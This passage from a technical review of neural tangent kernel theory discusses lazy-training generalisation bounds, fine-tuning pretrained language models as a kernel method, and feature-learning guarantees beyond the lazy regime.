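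These results do not show that the finite networks were training lazily, since their predictions would then have matched the kernel's apart from initialisation noise. They do show that the lazy theorems describe a method worth using on small samples, though the NTK may not be the best kernel. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues usually got better accuracy from the kernel that corresponds to training only the last layer, with about half the memory and computation.

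The other argument for lazy analysis is that its guarantees are complete. Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang point out that a bound in terms of the trained weights doesn't explain how training finds weights that both fit the data and keep the bound small. Ji and Telgarsky, for example, start from an assumption about the data and prove that gradient descent reaches a small error on new examples, without also assuming how training turns out. Outside the lazy regime, few theorems do this without a restricted data distribution or a specially designed training procedure. This advantage doesn't depend on the results of experiments on practical networks, but it applies only to networks that meet the theorems' conditions on width, and the experiments indicate that such networks would often be less accurate.

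### Fine-tuning pretrained models

Fine-tuning takes a network already trained on a large data set and continues training it on a smaller set for a particular task. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked why tuning a model with 10⁸ or more weights on a few dozen examples does not overfit badly. They extended the NTK to the Adam optimiser, which rescales each weight's gradient, and derived conditions under which a kernel describes fine-tuning. In experiments on 14 language tasks, fine-tuning often behaved like a kernel method when they phrased the task as filling in a missing word, as the model had done in pretraining.

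The laziness criterion κ of Chizat and colleagues suggests a reason. It is proportional to the distance between the model's initial outputs and the targets. A pretrained model that already gives roughly the right answers starts closer to the targets than a randomly initialised network, so it can fit the new examples before its gradients change much.

Later work mostly supports this account, with reservations. *Toward a Holistic Approach to Continual Model Merging* (2025) states that the linear approximation often fails for finite-width networks but largely holds in fine-tuning, where the weights of many pretrained models change little. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) cites empirical support for the approximation in pretrained language models and builds a fine-tuning method on it. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier work for merely assuming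 that the model stays close to its pretrained weights. It adds a penalty on the distance from those weights, which keeps fine-tuning in the linear regime by design.

Fine-tuning has an advantage for these bounds because the pretrained weights do not depend on the new examples, as long as those examples were not in the pretraining data. The pretrained layers that Rahbar and colleagues tested were likewise independent of the new examples. If fine-tuning is lazy and moves the weights by at most r, the bound rB/√n for a norm ball centred on the pretrained weights covers the fine-tuned model.

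The small samples that make fine-tuning lazy also make the bounds weak. With 24 examples and 95% confidence, the term 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n)) in the standard Rademacher theorem is 0.83, before any complexity term is added. With 2,400 examples it falls to 0.083, and a small r could give a useful guarantee. That guarantee would cover only fine-tuning, taking the quality of the pretrained features as given, and the measurements by Zhang, Wang and colleagues indicate that pretraining is not lazy.

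### Guarantees beyond the lazy regime

Several groups have tried to keep a complete guarantee while letting the weights move further. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *A Generalized Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis for Two-layer Neural Networks*, allow weight decay and random noise in every gradient step. Both can push individual weights far from their start, so the usual lazy proofs no longer apply. They therefore track the distribution of all the neurons' weights instead of each neuron. The NTK is an average over neurons, so it stays nearly the same if that distribution does, even when individual neurons move.

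The network has an output scale α and infinitely many neurons, and training runs in continuous time. It minimises

training loss + λ·KL(p, p₀),

where p is the distribution of the neurons' weights, p₀ is the initial Gaussian distribution, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Chen, Cao and colleagues prove that for large enough α the distribution stays near p₀ for all time, and the training loss falls exponentially to a floor of order λ²/α², if the data and the network's kernel stay fixed.

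The generalisation proof is a uniform-convergence argument over distributions. Suppose that a distribution p* of neurons, without the factor α, produces the correct labels, and let D be its chi-squared divergence from p₀ (another measure of difference). The minimiser then has a KL divergence of at most D/α² from p₀. The Rademacher complexity of the networks within a KL divergence M is at most 2Gα√(M/n), where G limits the activation function and its derivatives. The scale α cancels, as it did for the norm-ball bound, and with probability at least 1 − δ the error rate is at most

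(8G + 1)·√(D/n) + 6√(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

The divergence D severely restricts the targets. If p* is the initial Gaussian distribution shifted by a vector of length s, then D = e^(s²) − 1. A shift of 0.83 gives D = 1, and with G = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 the bound is 0.17. A shift of 3 gives D ≈ 8,100, and the bound's first term alone is about 8. A distribution concentrated on three neurons, like the teacher of Chizat and colleagues, has infinite divergence. The theorem covers such a target only if a more spread-out distribution represents the same function.

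In this proof, individual weights can move while the kernel stays close to its initial value, so weight movement alone does not imply feature learning. The analysis does not cover finite width, discrete steps or the ReLU activation, and it bounds the error of the exact minimiser, not of a network trained for a finite time.

Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang replace the linear approximation around the initial weights with a quadratic one, in which the layers of a three-layer network interact. They show that SGD or a variant of it escapes the saddle points that this creates. The trained network's population loss comes within ε of the best loss that any smaller target network with smooth activations achieves. The proof makes no assumption about the input distribution beyond normalising the inputs, and the number of training examples needed depends only logarithmically on the width of the trained network.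 However, the guarantee requires polynomial widths with large constants. A quadratic expansion may be too limited for practical networks, since Vyas and colleagues found that the higher-order counterparts of the NTK also change significantly during training.

The most direct feature-learning guarantees assume a simple data distribution. The hidden-direction example that Chen, Wang and colleagues use for their path-based bound comes from Bietti and others, who assume Gaussian inputs. They train a two-layer network in two stages, a schedule that practical training doesn't follow. The neurons first turn towards the hidden direction while the output weights stay frozen, and then the output weights train as well. All the neurons share one direction and differ only in their signs and in random biases that training never changes.

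The proof that training finds the hidden direction requires more data than the d^(s/2+2) examples that make the path-based bound small. The number of examples n must be at least of order (d + N)·d^(s−1)/λ⁴, where N is the number of neurons and λ is the strength of the weight decay. Because the path-based bound is small only if λ is below 1/√d, n must exceed d^(s+2). For a quartic target with a linear part (s = 1), the complete guarantee still needs fewer examples than kernels do, about d³ compared with d⁴. For a quartic target whose lowest part is quadratic (s = 2), both need about d⁴, so the advantage suggested by the bound alone disappears.
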